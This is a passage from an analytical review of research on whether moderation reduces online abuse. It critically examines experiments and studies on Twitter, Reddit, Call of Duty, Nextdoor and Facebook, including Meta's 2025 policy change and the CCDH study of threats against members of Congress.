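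The size of this effect is hard to believe, though. Ten minutes a week is about half an hour over the three weeks, averaged over everyone whose attacker was reported. If the 14 extra removals per 1,000 tweets caused all of it, each removal would have added about 36 hours to one person's time on Twitter, when the average was around five hours. Even if the effect were spread over all 270 penalties, each would have added nearly six hours, more than doubling the usual time. Unseen penalties may have been much more common than Twitter's messages suggested, or chance may have exaggerated the result.

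The later versions don't resolve this. Jiménez Durán's dissertation, *Essays on the Economics of Controversial Policies* (2022), gives the same estimates for authors and for the people they attacked. The abstract of a 2022 working paper from the University of Chicago's Stigler Center reaches the same conclusions, although it says moderation "can" slightly increase advertising revenue where the 2021 version said it does.

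A second experiment tested whether users in general value stricter moderation. Jiménez-Durán told half of 3,000 American Twitter users that Twitter acted on 3.6% of hateful tweets and the other half that it acted on 9.1%. Both figures were true, because the first was based on tweets that most annotators called hateful and the second only on those that all of them did. Users then said how much they would have to be paid to give up social media for a week. The average was about $34 in both groups. The typical participant had guessed that Twitter acted on 36%, so both figures may have sounded low.

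### Penalties in Call of Duty

In *Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games*, Li, Kocielnik and colleagues (2024) studied players of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare II in early 2023. Four of the ten authors worked for Activision, the game's publisher. Players could report one another for cheating or for offensive text, speech or names, and human moderators decided whether to impose a penalty.

The study reports that moderation reduced disruptive behaviour by up to 70% and playing by up to 12%. The 70% drop was for cheating, which has little to do with abuse, and the 12% drop was among people penalised for offensive voice chat. For offensive text chat, reports per match fell by 31% and the share of days on which people played fell by 4.5%.

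These effects come from comparing players whom moderators penalised on the day of the report with players penalised at least a week later. Before their penalty, the second group showed how people behave when nobody intervenes. Using only players who were eventually penalised is a sensible way to exclude false reports, but it may also exclude players who improved without a penalty. Some penalties may have been late because a player first had to collect a certain number of reports, and anyone who behaved well after the first report would never have reached that number. The comparison group may therefore contain too many players who carried on offending, which would make prompt penalties look more effective than they were.

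Li and colleagues used measures of play, such as kills, accuracy and distance travelled, to adjust for differences between the groups, but none of these shows how offensive a player had been. The researchers acknowledge that moderators may have dealt with the worst cases first.

Some penalties also prevented the offence directly. Moderators could mute a player or replace an offensive name with something like "User123", so other players no longer had the offensive speech or name to report. A fall in reports after such a penalty doesn't mean that the player has become more polite.

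The study provides little evidence about automated filtering, because players found the offences and people judged them. Its most relevant result is about the speed of penalties, since speed is the main advantage of software. In a second comparison, Li and colleagues measured behaviour after the penalty in both groups. Penalties within three days reduced reports for offensive text chat by 42% more than penalties after a week or longer, and reports for voice chat by 30% more. If that difference is real, immediate deletion by a classifier should deter people better than a moderator's decision days later. But the comparison has many of the same weaknesses as the first.

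### Removals by people and by bots

Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Volunteers there take varying amounts of time to remove a comment, so whether a user comments again before or after the removal is partly chance. Researchers can use this variation to separate the effect of the removal from the effect of a bad mood. According to Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, the removals reduced later rule-breaking, much as deletions did on Facebook.

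The method relies on a delay before removal, so it doesn't work for a classifier that deletes a comment as soon as it appears. The result also may not apply to automated removal on other platforms, because people who come to ChangeMyView have chosen a strict forum devoted to reasoned argument, and a removal by a volunteer there may mean more to them than an automatic notice from Facebook. The study is good evidence that removal can change behaviour, but it doesn't show that automated removal does.

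Automating removals may not weaken their effect on what people write next. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) compared how Reddit users behaved after different kinds of moderators removed their posts. Users were more likely to follow the rules, and less likely to censor themselves, after a bot removed their post than after a person did. One possible reason is that people take a bot's decision less personally. Another is that forums probably give bots the simplest rules to enforce, such as a required title format, and these are the easiest to follow next time. The study is observational, so it can't show that replacing a human moderator with a bot would improve behaviour.

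There is also little evidence that harsher penalties work better. In Call of Duty, milder penalties for offensive text reduced reports by 34% and stricter ones by 31%. On Facebook, a deletion with a warning prevented about as many violations in the first week as a deletion with a 24-hour suspension, though the two went to different kinds of users. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) found that Wikipedia editors blocked for more than a day were no less likely to offend again than those with shorter blocks. They were more likely to leave: 30% quit within a month, compared with 24%. Longer blocks presumably went to worse offenders, who might have reoffended even more often after a short one.

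## Whether warning writers or hiding posts from readers reduces abuse

A platform can also use a classifier without deleting anything. It can ask people to reconsider an insult before they post it, or publish the insult and hide it from readers. These measures are easier to test in randomized trials than deletion is, because the platform can give the feature to some users and change nothing for the rest, so nobody sees more abuse than usual because of the trial.

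### A prompt before posting

In early 2021, Twitter tested a prompt on people who were about to post an offensive reply. It showed them their draft and asked whether they wanted to review it. They could then post it unchanged, edit it or delete it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports the results for 219,052 users over six weeks. Users joined the trial the first time they wrote an English reply that scored above a set threshold. Half then got the prompt up to twice a day, and half never saw it.

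The threshold was high. Before the trial, the researchers had five people from a pool of annotators judge each of 1,929 replies that would have triggered the prompt, alongside the tweet it answered. For 95% of the replies, a majority judged the reply toxic. The researchers didn't measure recall, so it is unknown how many offensive replies scored too low to trigger the prompt. A needless prompt does little harm, so Twitter could have justified a much lower threshold by weighing that harm against the harm of missing abuse. But people would then have seen more prompts, and they responded less to each new one.

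Users who got prompts posted an average of 5.80 offensive replies, compared with 6.20 in the other group, a reduction of 6.4% (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 9%). Their total number of replies was 1.3% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The prompts therefore did not visibly reduce ordinary conversation, whereas people on Facebook commented less for at least a week after a deletion.

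### What people did with the prompt

After seeing the prompt, people posted 69% of the tweets unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. The researchers compared 100 revised tweets with the original drafts. Of these, 37 were less offensive, 3 were more offensive and 60 were as offensive as before. Those 60 included 23 with no real change and 18 where the writer had only disguised a swear word, usually with asterisks. In a separate check of 1,113 revised tweets, annotators judged 34% to be harmless.

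About 16% of prompts stopped an offensive tweet, 9% through cancellation and 7% through revision. The overall reduction was only 6.4% because most offensive replies apparently never triggered a prompt. Users in the group without prompts posted 6.2 offensive replies each but wrote only 2.1 tweets that qualified for a prompt. The limit of two prompts a day probably explains part of this gap.

By a rough estimate from these figures, nearly three-quarters of the benefit came from drafts that people cancelled or cleaned up after seeing the prompt, and the rest came from offensive tweets they never began. Users who got prompts drafted about 1.94 qualifying tweets each, so stopping 16% of them would prevent 0.31 offensive replies per person. These users also drafted 0.12 fewer qualifying tweets than the other group. The two effects add up to 0.43, close to the observed difference of 0.40.

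The effect on later tweets grew with repetition. In the group shown prompts, 4.3% fewer people drafted a second tweet that qualified for a prompt, and 12.9% fewer drafted a fifth. Twitter used the same algorithm to trigger prompts and to count offensive replies, so some of these drops may reflect people learning to disguise their wording. But even if asterisks fooled the algorithm every time, the disguised revisions would explain only about 0.08 of the 0.40 fewer offensive replies.

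Users cancelled 11% of tweets at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. People who went on to get five or more prompts responded to the first much as everyone else did, so they seem to have got used to the prompts. Katsaros and colleagues recommend changing the prompt's design from time to time to keep it effective. A six-week trial can't show whether a permanent prompt would still work after a year.

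The prompt may also have made the replies that people received slightly less offensive. Among replies to tweets that had qualified for a prompt, 2.9% were offensive in the group with prompts and 3.1% in the group without (p = 0.02). This comparison is less reliable than the main one because people in the group with prompts had cancelled some of their tweets, which therefore got no replies. If they tended to cancel the most provocative tweets, the rest would have drawn a smaller share of offensive replies even if the prompt had not improved any tweet that was posted.

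All three researchers worked at Twitter, which paid for the study. It is still the best evidence that a classifier can reduce how much abuse people write, because assignment was random and the sample was large. The reduction was small, but showing a prompt takes almost no resources.

### Advice from moderators and chatbots

Reddit's Post Guidance tells people what is wrong with their draft, which Twitter's prompt didn't do. It checks the draft against rules written by each forum's moderators, using text patterns rather than a machine-learning classifier. On r/AskReddit, for example, every title has to end with a question mark, so anyone who leaves it out sees a message explaining the rule and can't post until they fix the title.

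In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2025) tested the Post Guidance feature in 2023 on 97,616 users in 33 forums. People with the feature submitted 13% fewer posts, but the number of their posts that stayed up was 5.8% higher (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 11.2%). Moderators and their software removed 47% of these users' posts, compared with 57% in the other group. The automatic moderation tool removed 35% fewer of their posts and comments, and other users reported their posts 9% less often.

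Among users who submitted a post, human moderators removed 17.7% more posts from those with Post Guidance. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some users changed their wording just enough to get past the automatic tool, whose rules were often similar to the guidance. Guidance also affected who went on to post, so this comparison is less reliable than comparisons between the full groups.

The trial shows that specific advice helps people follow rules they might not know. It is weaker evidence about abuse, because the researchers didn't measure toxicity, and a rule such as "be kind" is hard to turn into a text pattern. People will usually add a missing question mark when asked, but a warning may do less to stop insults because people generally know when they are writing one.

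In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested chatbot conversations with people who had already posted abuse. They invited Reddit users who had recently had a comment removed in moderation, if Perspective also gave the comment a high toxicity score. Of those invited, 893 (12%) agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 553 of them to talk with the chatbot and used the rest as a comparison group.

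The first chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment. People were hostile in 29% of these conversations and showed some self-reflection in 12%. The researchers then had the chatbots ask about online behaviour more generally, and hostility fell to 11% while reflection rose to 34%. One participant explained that they had been raised to believe that not pushing back meant losing.

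But the conversations had no significant effect on how toxic people's comments were over the next four weeks, or on how likely moderators were to remove another of their comments. People who had reflected on their behaviour improved no more than those who hadn't. The people who had been most toxic beforehand also had the most hostile conversations with the chatbots, so the friendlier conversations tended to be with people who had less to change.

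The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. If offensive comments varied as much from person to person as they did on Twitter, a simple comparison of groups this size would detect only differences of about 40% or more as statistically significant. Foote and colleagues could detect smaller effects because they compared each person's comments before and after, but they would almost certainly have missed an effect of 6.4%. They also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much weaker than the chatbots of 2026. The timing may matter more than the model, since people saw Twitter's prompt before they posted but talked to the chatbots only after the quarrel.

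### Hiding toxic posts in the browser

Researchers outside a platform can test the effect of hiding posts without its help by changing what people's browsers display. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements that didn't mention toxicity, to install a browser extension. The extension recorded everyone's activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 participants and hid nothing from the other 351.

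The extension usually hid a post within half a second, and the next one moved up to fill the gap, so participants were unlikely to notice. The platforms couldn't detect the change either and kept sending equally toxic material to both groups.

The extension scored English text with Detoxify and hid anything above 0.3, the score for text that three in ten raters would call toxic. This is a low threshold. Jigsaw suggests 0.7 for research on harassment, and the sentence "Women are not as smart as men" scored 0.63. Even so, the average scores suggest that much of what the extension hid was toxic. Everything the platforms sent to these users averaged 0.064, and what remained after hiding averaged 0.017. The extension hid 6.6% of the total, so the hidden items must have averaged about 0.73, and many of them would also have been hidden at a threshold of 0.7.

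Most of what the extension hid was probably rude rather than hateful. It hid 7.2% of what Twitter sent these users, while Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29% of all tweets were hateful that September. If hateful tweets were as common in these users' feeds as on Twitter overall, they made up at most 4% of what the extension hid there.

The table shows the main effects as percentages of the average for all participants. The confidence intervals come from the published standard errors.

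| Outcome | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity of users' own Facebook posts | −30% | about −60% to 0% |
| Average toxicity of users' own tweets | −25% | −41% to −10% |
| Time on Facebook | −9% | −15% to −4% |
| Time on Twitter | −1% | −10% to +7% |
| Time on YouTube | −7% | −13% to −1% |
| Advertisements seen on Facebook | −27% | −36% to −17% |
| Advertisements seen on Twitter | −6% | −12% to +1% |
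| Time on 38 other social sites | +22% | +3% to +41% |

The finding that people wrote less toxic posts is important, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. It could be as small as 10% or as large as 41% on Twitter, and close to zero on Facebook. The effect on YouTube, where few participants commented, was not significant. The outcome is an average toxicity score, so it doesn't show how many abusive posts people wrote. One advantage over the Twitter trial is that participants didn't know about the filter, so they had no reason to disguise their wording.

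The results for time and advertising are more sensitive to the method. When the researchers calculated the margins of error to allow for each person behaving similarly from day to day, the fall in toxicity remained significant at the usual 5% level, but the fall in their combined measure of activity on all three platforms was significant only at the 10% level. The result for Facebook alone was more robust.

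The participants weren't typical users either. They did more than half of their Facebook and Twitter browsing on a computer, and Democrats were overrepresented. The extension didn't work on phones, so it hid only about 4.4% of what these users saw on Twitter and 2.8% of what they saw on Facebook. The effects were concentrated among people who had previously seen more toxic material than average. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a larger experiment with users' feeds, also found that total viewing changed most among people who had previously seen the most toxic material. The average effect may therefore be a poor guide to how filtering affects people who see little of it.

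### Whether abuse is contagious

Contagion is the idea that seeing abuse leads people to write it. They may copy the tone of a conversation, answer an insult with another, or gradually come to think of insults as normal. The extension experiment can't separate these explanations, but answering insults is enough to explain the result, since nobody can reply to an insult they never saw. At the end, about half of the participants rated the toxicity of seven posts, and the ratings were similar with and without the filter. So there was no sign that six weeks of filtered feeds had changed what people considered normal, though the sample was small.

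The spread of toxic speech between players is hard to measure without an experiment. Two players who swear at each other in the same match may both be reacting to a third, and it is often unclear who started it. Morrier and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Uncovering the Effect of Toxicity on Player Engagement and its Propagation*, using voice chat data from 4.5 million Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III players in late 2023. A classifier called ToxMod had flagged toxic speech.

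They used each player's record in earlier matches. If the game puts you with people who often swore at others in matches you didn't play, you are more likely to hear abuse today, for reasons that have nothing to do with your own behaviour or with today's events. Researchers call such an outside source of variation an instrumental variable. In its simplest form, the estimate is

effect of hearing abuse = difference in players' own abuse ÷ difference in how often they heard it.

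Suppose players hear abuse in 0.5% of matches with people who have a bad record and in 0.1% of other matches, and are abusive themselves in 0.12% of the first group and 0.08% of the second. Dividing the 0.04-point difference in being abusive by the 0.4-point difference in hearing abuse implies that hearing abuse raises a player's chance of being abusive by 10 percentage points. This method works only if the other players' records affect a player's behaviour solely through the abuse that player hears.

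Morrier and colleagues estimate that hearing one abusive player raises the chance that someone uses toxic language in the same match by 5.5 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on which team the abuse came from and who won. The usual rate is only 0.083%. For teammates who had chosen to play together, the estimate is 60 to 69 points, which is hard to accept as contagion because some people may be polite with strangers but always swear with a particular group of friends. For teammates matched by the game, the estimate is 1.6 to 2.1 points. This is more believable because those players didn't choose each other, and it is still 20 to 25 times the usual rate.

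Even the smaller estimate may be too high, because the data don't show who heard about a third of the toxic statements. If those gaps are random, the method divides by too small a difference in exposure and overstates the effect by about half. The corrected effect would still be large, but it applies to severe abuse that people hear live and can answer at once, and a post that someone scrolls past probably has a smaller effect.

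The browser experiment gives a better idea of how much contagion would add if a platform hid toxic posts from everyone. The extension cut the toxicity that people saw by 73% and made their own tweets 25% less toxic. If the effect is proportional, each 10% reduction in the toxicity people see reduces the toxicity they write by about 3.4%. If everyone had the filter, the posts that got past it would also become milder, so people would write about 28% less toxicity instead of 25%, and see about 80% less instead of 73%. Contagion would add little because the filter would already hide most of the toxicity that could spread.

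### The null result on Nextdoor

Grüning and Katsaros analysed the largest trials of hiding, two experiments with 100,000 users each on Nextdoor, a network where neighbours join with their real names and home addresses. They did not find that seeing offensive comments led people to write more of them. In the first experiment, in 2022, the software could hide an offensive comment only after someone had reported it. Many people had already seen it by then, and views of offensive comments fell by only 12%.

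In the second trial, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor used Perspective to score posts and comments almost as soon as people wrote them. It hid those that scored 0.7 or higher from half of the users. Those users saw 95% fewer offensive posts and about 70% fewer offensive comments. Over 60 days, they did not significantly change how often they visited, how much they posted or how much offensive material they wrote.

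Nextdoor users hardly ever saw abuse even without filtering, so hiding almost all of it couldn't change them much. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the browser experiment. By the averages Grüning and Katsaros report, offensive posts and comments made up about 0.13% of what unfiltered Nextdoor users saw. The browser extension hid 6.6% of what its users would have seen, a share about 50 times as large. The extension's lower threshold explains some of this difference, and Nextdoor's milder conversations probably explain much of the rest.

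Offensive writing was also so rare on Nextdoor that the trial couldn't measure it well. Users averaged about 0.002 offensive comments each, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.055. Even with 50,000 people in each group, a drop of a third would have been hard to distinguish from chance, so the trial could have missed a reduction of 25% or 30%, like those in the browser experiment.

Grüning and Katsaros attribute the null result, like the one for hiding on Facebook, to the lack of notice to users. The amount of abuse that people would otherwise have seen is a better explanation for why the browser experiment had a different result, since its participants' posts became less toxic even though nobody told them what the extension was hiding. Telling people when the platform hides their posts, as Grüning and Katsaros recommend, may well help anyway.

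### What hiding abuse costs a platform

Platforms that sell advertising earn more when people stay longer, so the losses on Facebook matter. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate that their filter cost Facebook and Twitter about $440 in advertising revenue over the six weeks, or roughly 60 cents per participant. That amount is small but would add up over billions of users. The researchers conclude that platforms face a trade-off between reducing toxicity and keeping people engaged, and they kept that conclusion when they revised the paper in May 2026.

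The researchers also ran a survey experiment to find out why toxic posts hold people's attention. They asked 4,120 American adults to copy out social media posts, and randomly varied whether one was toxic. Participants could open the comments below that post, but earned nothing for doing so. Those who had copied a sentence expressing hatred of Black people were 9.4 percentage points more likely to open the comments than those who had copied the same sentence about Mondays. For a profane insult, the increase over a polite version was 2.8 points and could be due to chance.

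People who had seen the hateful sentence also asked for $0.62 more, on an average of about $13.60, to copy out 100 similar posts. This is weak evidence that they disliked reading such posts, because the difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out participants from the pilot study. If the difference is real, people gave more attention to something they would rather not have read, and a platform that judges its feed by clicks would wrongly take their curiosity as a sign that they were satisfied.

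Some of the lost time went to competitors. By the central estimates, participants spent about 2.3 fewer minutes a day on the three filtered platforms and 1.8 more on other social sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. If only one platform filters, it may therefore lose advertising while its users see some of the same abuse elsewhere. If a law required all platforms to filter, people would have fewer unfiltered sites to move to, and each company would probably lose less.

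The trade-off doesn't appear everywhere. On Nextdoor, the published test statistics imply that hiding changed visits by between −3% and +1%, so a large loss of users is unlikely. A larger loss of advertising is possible, since the range there is −11% to +1%. In Call of Duty, the publisher loses playing time when players hear abuse, which delayed their next match by an average of 16 to 61 hours, depending on who spoke and who won. Activision paid for that study and employed one of its authors, but the result makes sense. Although a spectator may enjoy a quarrel on Facebook, a player insulted by a stranger during a game has good reason to stop playing.

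Changes to ranking have also had mixed effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative ways of ordering or choosing posts with 9,386 people during and after the 2024 American election. One of the five moved toxic posts down and constructive ones up. On average across the five, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These averages don't isolate the effect of moving toxic posts down, but they show that a less divisive feed need not drive people away. A researcher behind another ranking experiment, published in Nature in May 2026, similarly said in MediaCat's *Study* that the idea that removing divisive content reduces engagement "may be overstated".

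The browser experiment probably overstates the long-term loss to a platform. It recruited people who already used social media heavily despite the abuse, so the filter couldn't bring back anyone who had left because of abuse. It also lasted only six weeks, and each participant's friends still saw and wrote the same abuse. A platform that hid abuse from everyone for years might regain some of the people it had lost, but its advertising income would fall first.

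## What happened when whole platforms changed their moderation

Platforms sometimes change their moderation for everyone. Some people might leave in response, others might come back, and many would learn which abuse goes unpunished. The total amount of abuse afterwards reflects all of these reactions, which a trial that hides abuse from some users for a few weeks can't show. But a platform-wide change leaves no comparison group, and companies usually change several things at once, so the effect of the moderation change is hard to isolate.

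### Meta's decision to remove less

Meta relaxed its moderation in January 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company was "limiting legitimate political debate and censoring too much trivial content" (quoted in WIRED's *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules*, 2026). Meta still searched automatically for illegal content and severe violations, but relied more on user reports before acting on less severe ones. It continued to hide bullying from teenagers automatically.

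Meta also narrowed its hate speech policy to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). It ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and, after years of limiting political posts in people's feeds, began recommending them more actively. Any of these changes could affect how much abuse people write or see, so comparing Facebook before and after January 2025 doesn't isolate the effect of automatic detection.

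Removals fell quickly after Meta changed its moderation. Facebook acted on 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest number since 2018. Meta's software removed 35 million pieces of harmful content in the six months before the change and 17.2 million in the six months after, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). User reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. These figures probably count only removals that began with a user report, because they are too low to cover every report users sent. If so, the increase replaced about 3% of the lost automatic removals.

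Meta also estimated that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March, and by August it put the reduction at more than 75%. It did not explain how it had calculated the first figure, and mistakes can fall without any improvement in judgment if a platform removes fewer posts. If a platform removes a million posts a month and 15% of the removals are mistakes, the middle of Meta's own range for December 2024, then making half as many removals of the same quality would cut its mistakes from 150,000 to 75,000. It would also leave up 425,000 posts that the platform used to remove correctly. A 75% fall in mistakes is more impressive because, with half as many removals, it would mean that the error rate had dropped from 15% to 7.5%.

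### Why prevalence hardly moved

By late February 2025, less than two months after changing its moderation, Meta had seen no meaningful effect on the prevalence of violating content, according to its *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025). Over the whole first quarter of 2025, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views. This was still no higher than the 0.08–0.09% that Bickert (2022) reported for mid-2022 in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022*. According to Meta, hateful conduct did not become more prevalent at any point in 2025.

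Software removed 17.8 million fewer items in six months without a clear rise in the abuse people saw. One possibility is that most of the lost removals were mistakes, as critics who say Meta over-enforces would expect. Another is that prevalence is too coarse a measure to show the difference. On a hypothetical platform where 2 billion people each see 100 items a day, there would be 36 trillion views in six months. If all 17.8 million items were real violations and each was seen by 100 people, they would add 1.8 billion views of abuse. That is 0.005% of all views, or half the smallest step in Meta's published figures.

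The figure for hateful conduct is also hard to compare over time because Meta changed what it counts. If 0.020% of views went to hateful posts under the old rules, and a quarter of those views went to posts that the new rules allow, prevalence would fall to 0.015% even though people saw the same posts. A real rise of a third would then bring it back to 0.020%, and the series would look flat. To avoid this, Meta could label its samples under both sets of rules for a few quarters.

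Meta's figures make it unlikely that the typical user's feed filled with abuse in 2025. They are much less informative about people who attract a lot of abuse.

### Threats against members of Congress

In June 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published *Safety Off*, a study of nearly 8 million Facebook comments. The researchers collected comments on posts by the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers, covering the six months before and after Meta's moderation change. They used a classifier built on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, to find comments that probably broke Meta's current rules on violence, hateful conduct or bullying.

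Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026). Most news reports led with the fourfold increase in threats, but Ynetnews also reported the total number of comments in the sample, which rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. The shares in the table are calculated from these totals.

| | Number before | Number after | Increase | Share before | Share after |
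|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| Hate speech | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | 0.71% | 0.71% |
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | 2.5 times | | |

Bullying grew at the same rate as commenting overall. Threats and hate speech each grew by about 70% as a share of comments, well short of a fourfold rise. If threats had kept their earlier share, their number would still have risen to about 4,600, so growth in commenting accounts for roughly half of the increase in threats.

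For the politicians, the number of threats matters more than the share of comments that are threats. They received an average of 76 threats each in six months instead of 18, and more polite comments do not make those less frightening. But the share is the better guide to whether moderation got worse, because a platform that removes the same fraction of threats will leave up more of them when more people comment.

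#### What else could have raised the share

The growth in commenting may explain the higher share of threats. Before the change, most people who commented on a politician's posts were probably followers. When Meta began recommending political posts more widely, it would have shown them to more strangers, including opponents. If the usual commenters still posted 2.2 million comments containing 1,800 threats, the other 3.4 million comments would account for the remaining 5,800 threats, a rate of 0.17%. So if newcomers' comments were about twice as likely to be threats as the usual commenters' were, the whole increase could have happened without any change in moderation.

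The political situation also changed, with a presidential election in the first period and the start of a new administration in the second. If anything, the election should have raised the number of threats in the first period, which makes the later increase more striking. Threats against Donald Trump rose from 800 to 1,900, but he had gone from candidate to president, and the published summaries don't give the number of comments about him.

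The researchers could collect only comments that were still on Facebook, so their counts reflect both what people wrote and what Meta left up. If Meta had removed 40% of threats before the change and none afterwards, the visible share would have risen by two-thirds even if people had written threats at the same rate as before. Politicians and their readers would then have seen more threats because of the change in moderation, but the increase wouldn't show that looser rules had encouraged people to write them. If the researchers collected all the comments at the same time, the older ones had also had six more months to be deleted.

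CCDH reported an accuracy of about 79% after people checked the results. This may mean that 79% of the flagged comments broke a rule. If so, the classifier found about 1,400 real visible threats before the change and 6,000 after, which is still a fourfold increase. The figure can't mean that the classifier wrongly flagged 21% of all comments, because it flagged only about 1.3% of them. A constant rate of false positives can't by itself create a rise in the share of comments flagged. The comparison would be misleading only if the classifier made more mistakes in one period than the other, for instance because angry but harmless slogans became more popular in 2025. To check this, the researchers would need separate error rates for the two periods and for each type of abuse.

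Using Meta's current rules for both periods was a good choice because it prevented the narrowing of the rules from affecting the comparison. That narrowing may have affected Meta's own series. The choice also means the count leaves out comments that Meta used to forbid and now allows.

CCDH says the rise in abuse and the fall in enforcement tracked each other "almost exactly". This is weak evidence because there is only one period before the change and one after, so anything else that rose or fell between the two would track them as well. Monthly figures could show whether the share of threats jumped in January or rose gradually over the year. A comparison with political pages in a country where Meta kept its old system would be even better.

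The strongest evidence that Meta's enforcement was failing comes from individual comments in the study. WIRED sent Meta a list of examples, and many of them disappeared from Facebook hours before publication. They had apparently stayed up for about a year or more, although they seem to have broken even the looser rules.

#### How CCDH and Meta could both be right

Meta responded to the study by citing its steady figure for hateful conduct, which doesn't cover threats. Even for hate speech, that figure could miss a large increase in hate against the politicians in the study. If 1,000 people saw each of the 30,000 hateful comments on the hypothetical platform with 36 trillion views, those comments would account for 30 million views, or 0.00008% of the total. Hate against these politicians could increase a hundredfold before Meta's rounded figure had to change.

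The two sources also differ on which kind of abuse rose. In the CCDH data, hate speech increased as a share of comments, but bullying didn't. Meta's figures show a slight rise in bullying and no rise in hate speech. However, Meta's bullying figure leaves out violations that need context to recognise, so the two sources' bullying categories aren't the same.

Both organisations have a stake in the result, since Meta wanted to show that its new policy had done no harm and CCDH had predicted that abuse would surge. The evidence suggests that prominent politicians did receive far more visible abuse and that the average Facebook user barely noticed a change. It is unclear how much of the increase came from the weaker filters and how much from the greater reach of political posts. Meta has the deletion records that would help to answer this.

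An earlier study had a weaker design. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, collected 337,763 comments from the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between 1 January and 7 April 2025. It scored them with Perspective and its own antisemitism classifier, and urged Meta to reconsider its policy change. But Meta announced the change on 7 January, so the study had less than a week of earlier comments for comparison, all from just after New Year. Trump took office two weeks later, and almost any measure of political anger would have risen from such a quiet starting point. Meta has disputed this type of conclusion, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

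### Nudity and graphic violence

For other kinds of content, Meta does credit its software with changes in what people see. The table shows the main changes on Facebook since the end of 2024 and Meta's explanations for them.

| Content | Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | Q1 2025 | 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
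| Graphic violence | Q2 2025 | Increase | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Graphic violence | Q3 2025 | Increase, to 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Graphic violence | Q4 2025 | 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Graphic violence | First half of 2026 | 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |
| Nudity and sexual activity | First half of 2026 | 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |

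Graphic violence gives clearer evidence than bullying. Its share of views tripled within three quarters of the policy change, and Meta acknowledged that its efforts to reduce mistakes had caused the rise in the second quarter. It then tried to limit the damage, in part by improving its guidance for enforcement. When Meta adjusted its detection software at the end of the year, the share fell by about a fifth. Changes to platform-wide filters can therefore raise or lower the amount of forbidden material people see.

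The size of the effect is uncertain. Labelling changed in the third quarter, so it is impossible to say how much of the threefold rise was real. The increase in early 2026, which Meta attributes to real-world events, was slightly larger than the improvement it had credited to software a few months earlier. If a war or a disaster can raise the figure by a third in half a year, a quiet quarter can lower it, and a company may be tempted to credit its software for the fall. Meta was also due to change how it measured the prevalence of nudity in the same period.

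There are several reasons to doubt that bullying or hate speech would respond in the same way. Software can usually recognise a naked body or a corpse from the picture alone, but whether a comment is an insult depends on who is speaking to whom. Software makes nearly all of Facebook's removals for nudity but few of those for bullying, so improving it affects nudity removals much more. Removing a gory video an hour earlier can prevent many views, because such a video can reach millions of people, whereas an insult in a comment thread may have done most of its harm once its target has read it.

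These are also all changes in what people see, not in what they post. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021) described Meta's best-known success with abuse, a fall of more than half in the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook in a year. Meta credited both better technology and changes to the News Feed that reduced problematic content, but did not publish how much each had contributed.

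### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

When a law applies in only one country, researchers can compare that country with others, which they can't do when a platform changes its moderation worldwide. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which came fully into force in January 2018, required social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Companies that systematically failed to comply faced fines of up to €50 million. Neighbouring countries had no such law at the time.

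In *Combating Online Hate Speech* (2021), Andres and Slivko compared tweets by followers of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, with tweets by followers of Austria's Freedom Party. The two groups write in the same language and argue about similar subjects, but only one lived under the law. The calculation, called difference-in-differences, is

effect of the law = change in Germany − change in Austria.

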